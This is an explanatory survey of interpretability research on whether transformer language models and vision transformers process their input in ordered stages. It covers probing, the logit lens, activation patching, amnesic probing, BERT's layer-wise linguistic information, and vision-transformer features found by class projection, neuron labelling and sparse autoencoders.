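# Processing stages in transformer language models, and whether vision transformers have them too

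## What a processing stage is, and how a transformer handles text and images

A transformer is a neural network that turns its input into a list of vectors and passes the list through a stack of layers, each with its own learned weights. The design dates from 2017, when it was used for machine translation, and it now underlies large language models. Vision transformers (ViTs) apply nearly the same network to images. In either kind of model, a processing stage is a group of adjacent layers that do one recognisable kind of work, and a processing pipeline is an ordered series of steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Any such steps would arise during training, which adjusts the weights until the outputs are good; engineers don't write them into the network. Finding out whether different layers do different work therefore requires examining the trained model.

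Researchers have reported stages in both kinds of model. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed that language models go from word pieces to a predicted next word in four stages. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) found that some ViTs, after fine-tuning (further training on one specific task), first represent objects and then compare them. How much these findings establish depends on what the architecture already determines and on what exactly "stage" means.

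### One sentence through the layers

A tokenizer first cuts an unfinished sentence such as "The Colosseum stands in the city of" into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A rare word such as "Colosseum" often becomes several tokens. The model then looks up each token in a fixed vocabulary that has one learned vector per entry. From then on, the model keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream.

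Every layer changes the residual stream by adding to it, twice. In slightly simplified notation from Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the vector $x_i$ for token $i$ goes through layer $l$ as follows:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h(i), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

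The first addition comes from the attention heads, the components that copy information from some tokens to others. A head computes

$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where the weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one and depend on how well token $i$ matches token $j$ under another learned matrix. Where a head copies from and what it copies are thus separate matters, a point that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made central to the analysis of these models. The literature speaks of a head "reading" from one token's residual stream and "writing" to another's. Both words stand for matrix multiplication, followed in the case of writing by an addition. The condition $j \le i$ means that information about "Colosseum" can reach the final "of", while nothing flows the other way.

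The second addition comes from the MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Most current models also rescale the vector before attention and again before the MLP.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For "Rome" to get the highest probability, the network has to join the pieces of "Colosseum", supply the city, and use an attention head to bring the result to the last position. The equations for the model don't specify which layer performs each of these steps.

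### One image through nearly the same layers

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer to images with as few changes as they could. A model with patches 16 pixels wide divides a colour photograph 224 pixels square into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch is a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels, three colour values each). A learned linear map converts each patch directly into a vector, without looking it up in a vocabulary.

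Before the first layer, the model adds a CLS token, an extra learned vector that corresponds to no part of the image, bringing the total to 197 tokens. It also adds a learned position vector to each token. These position vectors hold no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training, so the model has to learn from data that the fifteenth patch lies directly beneath the first.

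The layers then make the same two additions as in a language model, except that each head's sum runs over all the tokens. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each and about 86 million parameters. At the end, a classification head computes a score for each class from the CLS vector alone. Information about a dog in the lower left corner therefore affects the label only if attention has moved it to the CLS token by then.

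### Why the architecture does not force stages

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream without replacing what is already there, so the vector that reaches layer 9 is the original embedding plus the outputs of layers 1 to 8. A layer can therefore read the output of any earlier layer, not just the one before it. Elhage and colleagues describe these connections as "virtual weights". Multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of any later layer shows how much of the earlier layer's output the later one picks up. That output stays in the stream unless another layer cancels it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses this property to explain how attention heads can recover information many layers after it entered the stream.

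Ferrando and colleagues work through a case small enough to write out. Reduce a model to two layers, each with a single head that consists of one matrix, $W_1$ or $W_2$, and let $W_U$ be the unembedding. Expanding the additions gives

$$f(x) = xW_U + xW_1W_U + xW_2W_U + xW_1W_2W_U$$

The first term uses neither layer, each of the middle two uses one layer on its own, and only the last passes through both layers in sequence. Depending on its learned weights, a trained model of this shape could rely mostly on the last term, or entirely on the terms where the layers act separately. In the latter case, its layers would not form a pipeline. Large models have the same structure with far more terms.

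The architecture lets a layer use the outputs of earlier layers but not later ones, so a computation with two dependent steps needs at least two layers, with the steps in the right order. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the basic pattern, in which a head in the first layer writes to the residual stream and a head in the second layer reads the result.

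Space in the residual stream is also limited. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP typically has four times as many internal units as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the MLP units in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one. They saw hints that some components clear out old information to make room. If so, some early results may not last to the late layers, which would push a model towards an orderly sequence. But this would be a tendency of trained models, which researchers have to find by experiment.

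### Four claims that share one word

When researchers say that a model has stages, they may be asserting any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. A property of the input becomes readable from the internal vectors at a certain depth.
2. The kind of operation the layers perform changes with depth.
3. Later layers causally depend on what earlier layers computed.
4. The steps are the same across models.

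Researchers use two tools to test what information can be read from a model's internal vectors. A probe is a small classifier that they train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors at one layer. If it does well on examples it was not trained on, the vectors at that layer encode the property in some form. The logit lens applies the model's final output layer to an intermediate vector, which gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the remaining layers.

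Ferrando and colleagues review the known weaknesses of both tools. A probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model has represented. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomised labels and see how well it still scores. The logit lens gives implausible predictions in some models. More fundamentally, the vectors can encode a property that has no effect on the output, so even a perfect probe is only evidence of a correlation.

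To show that the operation changes with depth, researchers have to measure what the components do at each layer. Lad and colleagues, for example, computed the share of attention that goes to the five preceding tokens and the size of the attention output relative to the MLP output. Lepori and colleagues scored each head by how much of its attention leaves the object it starts from. Such measurements describe the computation more directly than a probe does, though attention weights on their own are a poor guide to what influenced an answer. Lad and colleagues also caution that the boundaries between their stages are fuzzy and that more than one stage can run at the same time.

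Testing for causal dependence requires intervening on the model. Ablation removes a component, or replaces its output with zero or an average, to measure the effect on performance. If performance collapses, the model depended on that component for those inputs. Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, copies internal values from a run on one input into a run on another. If the answer changes to match the first input, the copied values carried information that the rest of the network used. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, copying a single MLP output from another prompt changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

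Neither intervention proves a pipeline by itself. Suppose that ablating layer 3 ruins the answer. Layer 8 may have needed layer 3's result, or layer 3 may have been adding to the output directly, like the separate terms in the two-layer example. Path patching can tell these cases apart, because it changes what one component contributes along a chosen route and leaves its other effects alone. Researchers who map enough such routes arrive at a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use a formal criterion for a good one. Let $E$ be all the connections in the model, $E_C$ those in the circuit, and $M$ a measure of performance on the task. The circuit is faithful if

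$$M(E) - M(E_C) \le \epsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\epsilon$. In their experiments, the connections outside the circuit carry values from a corrupted input that lacks the relevant information.

Interventions can mislead too. Setting a component's output to zero may put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, and that unusual state, rather than the missing output, may cause the damage. Later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, which makes an important component look dispensable. A patching result also holds only for the inputs being contrasted.

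The remaining claim, that stages are the same across models, requires taking the same measurement on many models. Lad and colleagues based their proposed stages on eight language models, and Lepori and colleagues found their pipeline in several pretrained ViTs but not all. If attention curves bend at similar depths in eight models, the curve is general, but whether the same causal chain produces it is a separate question. Lad and colleagues' models also all learned to predict the next token, so it is hard to say whether their agreement comes from the transformer design or the training task. Vision transformers help because they keep most of the design and change the task.

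### What changes when the input is an image

Vision transformers also take a different kind of input, which affects the research methods as much as the models. A text token is a discrete symbol, so a researcher can build a pair of inputs for activation patching by swapping one city's name for another's and leaving every other token unchanged. An object in a photograph spreads over many patches, most of which also contain background, and there is no vocabulary of replacements to choose from. Żukowska and colleagues cut out the object with a segmentation mask and use an inpainting model to fill the hole. Lepori and colleagues drew artificial images in which each object fits exactly within one patch or four, because the methods they borrowed from language research assume meaningful discrete inputs. This makes their causal evidence cleaner, but their images are less like ordinary photographs.

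Patches also carry less information of their own. He, Chen and colleagues (2021) observe in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* that a model can often fill in a missing patch from its neighbours with little understanding of the scene, whereas predicting even a few missing words seems to require a good deal of understanding. Early layers may have less to assemble from patches, or may do a different kind of assembling.

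In a GPT-style language model, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, whereas in most ViTs every patch can attend to every other patch from the first layer on. The architecture of these ViTs doesn't force them to process small neighbourhoods before relating distant regions, so any that work in that order learned to do so in training.

Vision transformers also differ in their training objective. The original ViT learned to predict the labeled class of each image. CLIP learned to match images with their accompanying text, using 400 million pairs (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). For a batch of $N$ pairs, training pulls the image vector and the text vector of each true pair together and pushes the $N^2 - N$ false pairings apart. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, each batch has more than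 a billion false pairings.

DINO uses no labels or text. Caron, Touvron and colleagues call the method self-distillation in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021). A "student" network receives large and small crops of an image, a "teacher" network receives only the large ones, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. DINOv2 is a later model in the same series.

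Next-token prediction, the usual objective for language models, is rare in vision. *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024) describes an exception, a family of ViTs that learn to predict the next patch while a mask hides later patches. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (late 2025), Yan, Liang and colleagues still called next-pixel prediction "under-explored", and their study began with images of only 32 × 32 pixels.

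The masked autoencoder (MAE) of He and colleagues offers direct evidence that the training objective shapes the late layers. Training hides 75% of an image's patches. An encoder processes the visible ones, and a small decoder, discarded after training, predicts the missing pixels. A linear classifier on the frozen encoder's output reached 65.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, when the decoder had one layer, and 73.5% when it had eight. Fine-tuning the whole encoder nearly erased the gap (84.8% against 84.9%). He and colleagues argue that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, and that a deeper decoder handles more of the reconstruction, leaving the encoder's final vectors more abstract. If so, a probe can find different things near the top of two ViTs with the same encoder architecture because of what was attached to the end during training.

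## Reading grammar and meaning from the layers of BERT

Before neural networks became dominant, programs usually analysed text with a chain of separate modules. One module tagged each word's part of speech, the next worked out the grammar of the sentence, and others picked out names, determined who did what to whom, and matched pronouns to the things they refer to. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT, a transformer with no such modules, represents the same kinds of information in roughly the same order, from its lower layers to its higher ones. The title is stronger than the evidence, because the experiments used probes, which measure only the depth at which a property becomes readable. The results therefore support only the weakest of the four claims about stages.

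BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides, so its attention runs in both directions, as in most vision transformers but not in GPT-style models. It also learns to tell whether one sentence follows another. Tenney and colleagues used the two standard English versions, BERT-base with 12 layers and BERT-large with 24, both trained on 3.3 billion words. They froze BERT's weights so that training the probes could not change what the model had learned.

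### The tasks and the probe

Tenney and colleagues chose eight labelling tasks and put them into one format. The probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label. The table illustrates the tasks with an invented sentence, "Maria lent Tom her car after the storm caused a flood."

| Task | Words given to the probe | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | lent | verb |
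| Constituents | her car | noun phrase |
| Dependencies | Maria; lent | subject |
| Named entities | Maria | person |
| Semantic roles | lent; Tom | recipient |
| Coreference | Maria; her | same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | lent; Maria | was aware of the event |
| Relation classification | storm; flood | cause and effect |

The probe never receives the rest of the sentence. If it can identify "Maria" as the subject of "lent", BERT's attention heads must already have brought the necessary context into those vectors. Tenney and colleagues scored every task with F1, a measure that combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the probe finds.

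### Two measures of depth

To find out where in the network each kind of information sits, Tenney and colleagues used two measures. For the first, they gave the probe a weighted sum of all the layers and let training set the weights. With $h_i^{(\ell)}$ as the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and layer 0 as the embedding before any attention, the probe for task $\tau$ receives

$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

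where $\gamma_\tau$ is a learned scale and the weights $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ are positive and sum to one. The centre of gravity is the average layer under those weights:

$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

A high value means that the probe drew mostly on high layers. It doesn't reveal how many layers the probe needed to get an answer right, which is what the second measure estimates. For this one, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, the first with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. If $F_\ell$ is the test score of the probe with access to layers 0 to $\ell$, the gain from layer $\ell$ is $g_\ell = F_\ell - F_{\ell-1}$, and the expected layer is the average depth of the gains:

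$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{1 \cdot g_1 + 2 \cdot g_2 + \dots + L \cdot g_L}{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_L}$$

Take an invented model with four layers. On some task the probe scores 60 from the embeddings alone, then 75, 85, 88 and 90 as it gains access to each further layer. The gains are 15, 10, 3 and 2, which add up to 30. The expected layer is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 15 + 2 \cdot 10 + 3 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 2}{30} = \frac{52}{30} \approx 1.7$$

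On a harder task the scores might be 50, 52, 55, 65 and 70. The gains are then 2, 3, 10 and 5, and the expected layer is 58/20 = 2.9. Neither figure counts the examples that the probe got right at layer 0 or those it still got wrong with all four layers. This matters because in one of the datasets the probe already got 89% of part-of-speech tags right at layer 0.

### The order that Tenney and colleagues found

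On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was generally the same in BERT-base and BERT-large, with each task at about the same position relative to the top of the network. Named entities are harder to place. The paper's abstract lists them between parsing and semantic roles, but their expected layer is low because many names need hardly any context, so the probe labelled them correctly after layer 1. A long tail of harder cases took many more layers.

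The two measures agree much more closely on the order of the tasks than on their depth. In BERT-large, the largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were highest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to the many easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. The highest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still improved the score. BERT therefore has no single parsing layer, and any layer number quoted from this work depends on which measure was used.

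The tasks also differed in how sharply they were localised. The weights for syntactic tasks were concentrated in a few layers, while those for proto-roles and relation classification were close to uniform, and the scores for these two tasks rose slowly through nearly the whole network. When the weights are nearly uniform, their centre of gravity lies near the middle of the network whatever the task is.

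### Sentences that went out of order

Tenney and colleagues also followed individual sentences through BERT-base. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", "toronto" is a baseball team, but the early probes labelled it as a place. The label changed to "organisation" somewhere in layers 3 to 7, according to their conference poster. By layer 2 or 3, the probe for semantic roles had already identified Toronto as the one being "smoked", so semantic roles, supposedly a later step, were settled before the entity label.

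Another sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is a television network. The probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. The part of speech changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity type changed to organisation in layers 4 to 5. The probe began to label the network as the agent of the blackout only in layers 6 to 9. The labels changed in roughly the textbook order, although the first ones were wrong at every level.

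Tenney and colleagues interpret such cases as BERT using high-level information to correct low-level decisions. They may be right, but the traces only show that one prediction changed after another had settled. A separately trained probe made the prediction at each depth, and nobody intervened on the semantic role to see whether the entity label would then stay wrong. The researchers also searched for ambiguous sentences, so we can't estimate from these examples how often this happens. The examples do show that individual sentences needn't follow the order found on average.

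### What an average depth can hide

The expected layer reduces a whole curve to one number. In the invented four-layer model, suppose a task gains 15 points at layer 1, nothing at layers 2 and 3, and another 15 at layer 4. Its expected layer is 2.5, the same as for a task that gains 7.5 points at every layer or one that gains 15 points at each of layers 2 and 3. These three patterns describe quite different processing in the network. Two tasks with clearly different expected layers can also have gains that overlap across most of the layers.

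A subtler problem is that the tasks use different datasets. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) reproduced the findings of Tenney and colleagues but disputed their interpretation. It defines an example's context length as the smallest number of tokens a system must process to get the example right. If examples with long contexts need more layers regardless of the task, then a task whose dataset has many of them will appear to rely on deeper layers.

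In an invented example, parsing takes 2 layers on short contexts and 6 on long ones, while entity labelling takes 3 and 7. Parsing is earlier in both groups. But if 80% of the parsing examples are long and only 20% of the entity examples are, the averages are 5.2 for parsing and 3.8 for entities, and the order flips. The study found this reversal in BERT, where dependency parsing could appear to be processed in higher layers than named entities even though its expected layer was lower in every range of context lengths. Changing the mix of context lengths in the datasets could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

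Seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, and about 96% of them could not be produced, so the type of task evidently does constrain the depth. The study undermines only the finer ordering of neighbouring tasks, which was never very secure for named entities.

de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, approached the question from another side. They probed a Dutch BERT and a multilingual BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, using Dutch data for parts of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference. Both models showed roughly the familiar order, and the curves for tagging and parsing hardly changed between Wikipedia text and news. The most useful layers came consistently earlier in the multilingual model than in the Dutch one. In most cases the weights peaked somewhere in layers 5 to 9 and then fell. De Vries and colleagues suggest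 that the last layers have to turn the vectors back into specific word pieces, at the expense of general categories.

Some of these curves are based on small differences in accuracy. Named entity accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 99.1%, so the variation with depth on that task comes from about one example in a hundred. Coreference accuracy varied more, from 63.0% to 72.9%.

The more telling part of the study breaks a single task into its categories. De Vries and colleagues trained a part-of-speech probe on each layer of both models, 26 probes in all, and set aside the 85% of tokens that every probe got right. On the remaining 1,720 tokens the categories went separate ways:

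- Closed classes, the small fixed sets such as determiners and pronouns, improved for about six layers and then held steady.
- Nouns and proper nouns became readable early and stayed fairly stable.
- Verbs kept improving for longer.
- Adjectives and adverbs peaked and then became harder to identify in the later layers.

The label predicted for a single word could also change from layer to layer. In one sentence, the Dutch probes correctly labelled "maar" ("but") as a conjunction at most layers, but mislabelled it as an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10. Saying that part-of-speech tagging happens early is a fair summary of the total score, but it doesn't describe any of these curves well.

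### Readable information and used information

The results so far concern what a probe can extract, which the model may not use. For example, if a property lies along some direction $u$ in the residual stream, and every later weight matrix $W$ gives $uW \approx 0$, it has almost no effect on the rest of the network. Later layers can also use a property in a form that a simple probe can't detect. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged both limits in their paper, and both also apply to probes for image content in vision transformers.

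One way to test whether BERT uses a property is to remove it from the model's vectors. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT-base's vectors, then used projection to remove the directions the classifier relied on. They trained a new classifier on what remained, removed its directions too, and repeated until no classifier did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. They then fed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because any damage to the vectors may hurt the predictions.

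The table gives results as percentages at the final layer, with no words masked. Before any removal, BERT predicts about 94% of the words correctly in this setting.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removing the property | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
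| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of the gap between what a probe can find and what BERT uses to predict words. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, far above chance, yet removing that information very slightly improved word prediction. BERT does use part of speech, however. Without it, BERT's predictions for "and", "of" and "a" in some sentences became "rotate", "say" and "final".

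The dependency result is weaker evidence than its very large drop suggests. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the vectors' 768 directions, and removing random directions did nearly as much harm. They also report almost no correlation (0.085) between how readable a property was and how much its removal hurt, but six properties are too few to establish much either way, and the individual cases are more informative.

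Elazar and colleagues then removed properties from earlier layers and let the rest of the network run. This is more precise than deleting a whole layer, because the rest of the vector stays intact. With the words visible, as in Tenney and colleagues' experiments, removing coarse part of speech did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where it lowered word-prediction accuracy by 41 percentage points. Tenney and colleagues, however, had placed part of speech lowest of all. The two studies agreed more closely on named entities, for which the upper layers mattered most in both.

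The late peak for part of speech is probably due in part to the method, because the model has nine layers left to rebuild the information after a removal at layer 3 but only one after a removal at layer 11. Rebuilding a word's part of speech can't be very hard when the word is visible in the input. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. After removals from higher layers, they lost 17 to 46 points.

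The results changed when they masked the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training. Removing part-of-speech information now did the most damage around layer 3 and again at layer 12. For named entities the worst layer was 4, and for phrase boundaries it was layers 5 to 7. Part of speech still comes first, as in the pipeline, but phrase structure now follows named entities. Probes could read the masked word's part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, so the network apparently relied on this information around layer 3, where a probe could barely find it.

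In one masked experiment, Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech at layer 2, and probes on all the later layers then reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, against 32% for constant guessing. The information about a word's category in those layers therefore seems to depend on something present at layer 2. However, the method removes only what a linear classifier can find, along with anything that happens to correlate with it, and Elazar and colleagues urge caution about interpreting the results causally.

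Later work has found the same gap by comparing probes with behaviour. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) used a set of probes to recover each sentence's grammatical tree from language models' vectors. It also tested the models on minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one is grammatical. The probes' accuracy did not convincingly predict the models' results on these pairs.

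### The order without a grammar probe

Some evidence for the ordering doesn't depend on probes trained with grammatical labels. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the vectors that ordinary sentences produce at each layer, and then measured how improbable the vectors of an odd sentence were under it. The surprisal of a vector $x$ at a layer with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ is, up to a constant,

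$$-\log p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Li compared normal sentences with anomalous ones in BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and XLNet. Errors of grammar and word form raised surprisal at earlier layers than errors of meaning did. In RoBERTa, sentences that only violated common sense did not stand out at any layer. Surprisal in the lowest layers mostly tracked how rare a word was. The method has its own limitations, but it isn't affected by context length in a labelled dataset or the skill of a trained classifier, so its agreement with the probes is some evidence for their results.

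For newer and larger models, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) calls syntax followed by semantics the "emergent consensus" and partially confirms it with linear, geometric methods. It also finds only a partial dissociation between the two. The evidence mainly supports the broad form of the 2019 claim. In several models, and by more than one method, information about the form of words and sentences tends to become available at lower layers than information about meaning and reference. The exact sequence of five tasks is much less certain, and so is the idea that each step feeds the next. None of these studies removed part-of-speech information at a low layer and checked whether coreference failed higher up, as it should in a full pipeline.

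## Reading image content from the layers of a vision transformer

An image has no parts of speech, so researchers need other labels to find out what the layers of a ViT contain. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) adapted the logit lens to image classifiers, using the classes that the model had already learned to predict. Studies from 2025 and 2026 also looked for colours, textures, curves and object parts. They broadly agree that simple content appears first, but they offer much less evidence that later layers build on it.

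### Projecting patches onto the classes

A ViT's classification head is a matrix $E$ with one row per class, and the model normally applies it only to the final CLS vector. Patch vectors have the same length, however, so the multiplication works for any token at any depth. Vilas and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Take the vector $x_i^{b}$ of token $i$ after layer $b$.
2. Compute $E x_i^{b}$, which gives one score per class.
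3. Sort the classes from the highest score to the lowest and find the position of the correct one, counting from zero.
4. Convert the position into an identifiability score, where $|C|$ is the number of classes:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{position of the correct class}}{|C|}$$

A patch scores 1 if it ranks the correct class first. With 1,000 classes, a patch that ranks the correct class 51st still scores 0.95, so a high average doesn't mean that most patches identify the object. The table gives a stricter measure, the share of patches that score exactly 1, at the last layer of each of the seven models in the study. The study used photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlines of the objects.

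| Model | Patches that rank the correct class first (%) | Images with at least one such patch (%) | Images the model classifies correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (12 layers, 32-pixel patches) | 60.7 | 95.6 | 81.7 |
| ViT-B/16 (12 layers, 16-pixel patches) | 67.0 | 97.5 | 85.7 |
| ViT-L/16 (24 layers) | 72.6 | 97.1 | 86.0 |
| Pretrained with cleaner labels | 78.5 | 95.5 | 86.3 |
| With an added module that aligns patches with classes | 79.6 | 96.3 | 85.0 |
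| Averages its patches instead of using a CLS token | 52.1 | 98.5 | 84.1 |
| Fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 (only 100 classes) | 90.4 | – | – |

Vilas and colleagues conclude from the last two columns that some patches retain the correct class even when the model misclassifies the image. But the comparison favours the patches, because each image has dozens or hundreds of them and only one has to give the correct class.

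Class information built up gradually. In every model, the average score rose over the layers for both CLS and patch tokens. Patches showing the object reached high scores earlier than patches showing the background, but both scored high in the deep layers.

Vilas and colleagues also measured what attention and the MLPs contributed, by counting the tokens whose score for the correct class rose at each step. Attention raised the score more often than chance in at least some layers of every model. The MLPs mostly did so less often than chance, then peaked around the second-to-last layer. A plausible architectural reason for this peak is that patch content can last reach the CLS token in the final layer's attention step, which comes before that layer's MLP. In the model that averages its patches, the final MLP can still change the answer through them, and that model's MLPs had the most influence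 in the last layer. Some late MLP units have a clear meaning. Vilas and colleagues found one in layer 11 of ViT-B/32 that promotes racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball together.

### Checking the projection by intervention

In ViT-B/32, Vilas and colleagues set the attention between different patches to zero. The share of patches that ranked the correct class first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. When they instead blocked information flowing from the CLS token to the patches, the share did not change.

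They also removed patches from the input. Removing the object's patches lowered the share of background patches whose top-ranked class was correct from 56.24% to 38.68%, so more than a third were still correct without the object. Removing the background lowered the same share among object patches from 71.91% to 44.70%. The model therefore combines the object with its usual surroundings. These experiments show that patches depend on one another for class information, but they don't establish an order of steps.

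Vilas and colleagues also compared the projection with ordinary linear probes. They trained a probe for each token position and layer, then removed patches in the order of the probes' scores. In some inner layers the probes identified the class more accurately than the projection did, but their scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the model's decision. An importance score based on the projection worked better. ViT-B/32 kept or even improved its accuracy when the patches this score ranked lowest, up to 60% of the total, were removed. The test was somewhat uneven, because the importance score also used gradients through the CLS token's attention, while the probe scores depended only on the content of each patch. Still, the result matches findings on BERT, where probes could detect properties that the model hardly used.

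### Naming what each layer responds to

The projection can detect a zebra but not a stripe, because "stripe" isn't one of the classes. To cover simpler content too, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) gave individual neurons one-word labels in *From Colors to Classes*. Their method collects the images that activate a neuron most and uses CLIP to find the best match among 20,000 common English words. They applied it to the 768 MLP outputs in each of 12 layers, in four ViTs that share an architecture but differ in training: a supervised ViT, DINOv2, CLIP and a masked autoencoder.

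Colours were the main category in the first layer of all four models and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The labels also grew more varied. In the supervised model's first layer, 19 neurons had the label "green", whereas in late layers most labels appeared only once or twice.

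The details varied with the training method. Almost half of the labelled neurons in the masked autoencoder's middle layers responded to textures and materials. About a quarter of the neurons in CLIP's late layers responded to activities such as golf or cooking, which Dorszewski and colleagues attribute to its training on captions. In DINOv2, the share of neurons responding to places and activities peaked in the middle layers, and the share responding to objects rose steeply at the very end.

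These percentages leave out more than half of the neurons. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only those whose label fitted better than the average for their layer, around 310 to 330 out of 768. They sorted the words into categories using chatbots and some manual correction. The method also describes each neuron with a single word, which is often inadequate because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

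### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Researchers first used SAEs on transformers to study language models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained them on the residual stream of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, one for each layer. For a vector $x$, their version computes

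$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

The list $z$ has many more entries than $x$, but TopK sets all except the $k$ largest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because only $k$ entries can be nonzero for each vector, the reconstruction is closer when each entry, called a feature, captures a pattern that recurs across images. Nobody specifies these patterns in advance, so people have to name them afterwards by looking at the patches and images where each feature is strongest.

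Kim and colleagues annotated 200 features per layer in each model, about 6,600 in total. To check that the features were worth naming, they first ran a blind comparison. Both the researchers and 16 volunteers without expertise in the field rated SAE features as easier to interpret than raw neurons at every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some of these seemed to represent the narrow space between two objects, or a vanishing point.

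The named features progressed from colours and lines to object parts and whole objects, with similar patterns in all three models. The earliest features were very local. One in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies within a single patch. A feature a few layers later responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

Two families of features got closer study:

- **Curves.** Kim and colleagues drew artificial images of curves at various angles. Each curve feature in an early layer responded to a particular angle, and together the features covered the full range.
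- **Positions.** Some features respond to a location whatever the image shows. In early layers they pick out particular rows, columns or patches, and in deeper layers they cover broader areas. Together they cover the whole image.

The model evidently learned the layout of the patches during training.

*VisualScratchpad* (2026) extends the progression to a larger model, a 24-layer CLIP. It describes SAEs on six of the layers, with colours and simple textures early, objects in the middle and whole scenes late. "Middle" is loose here, since the layer chosen for its object features was number 18. Other evidence suggests that SAE features correspond to things people recognise. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAE features from DINOv3, learned without labels, matched human-labelled parts of scenes better than three simpler methods did on almost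 every measure.

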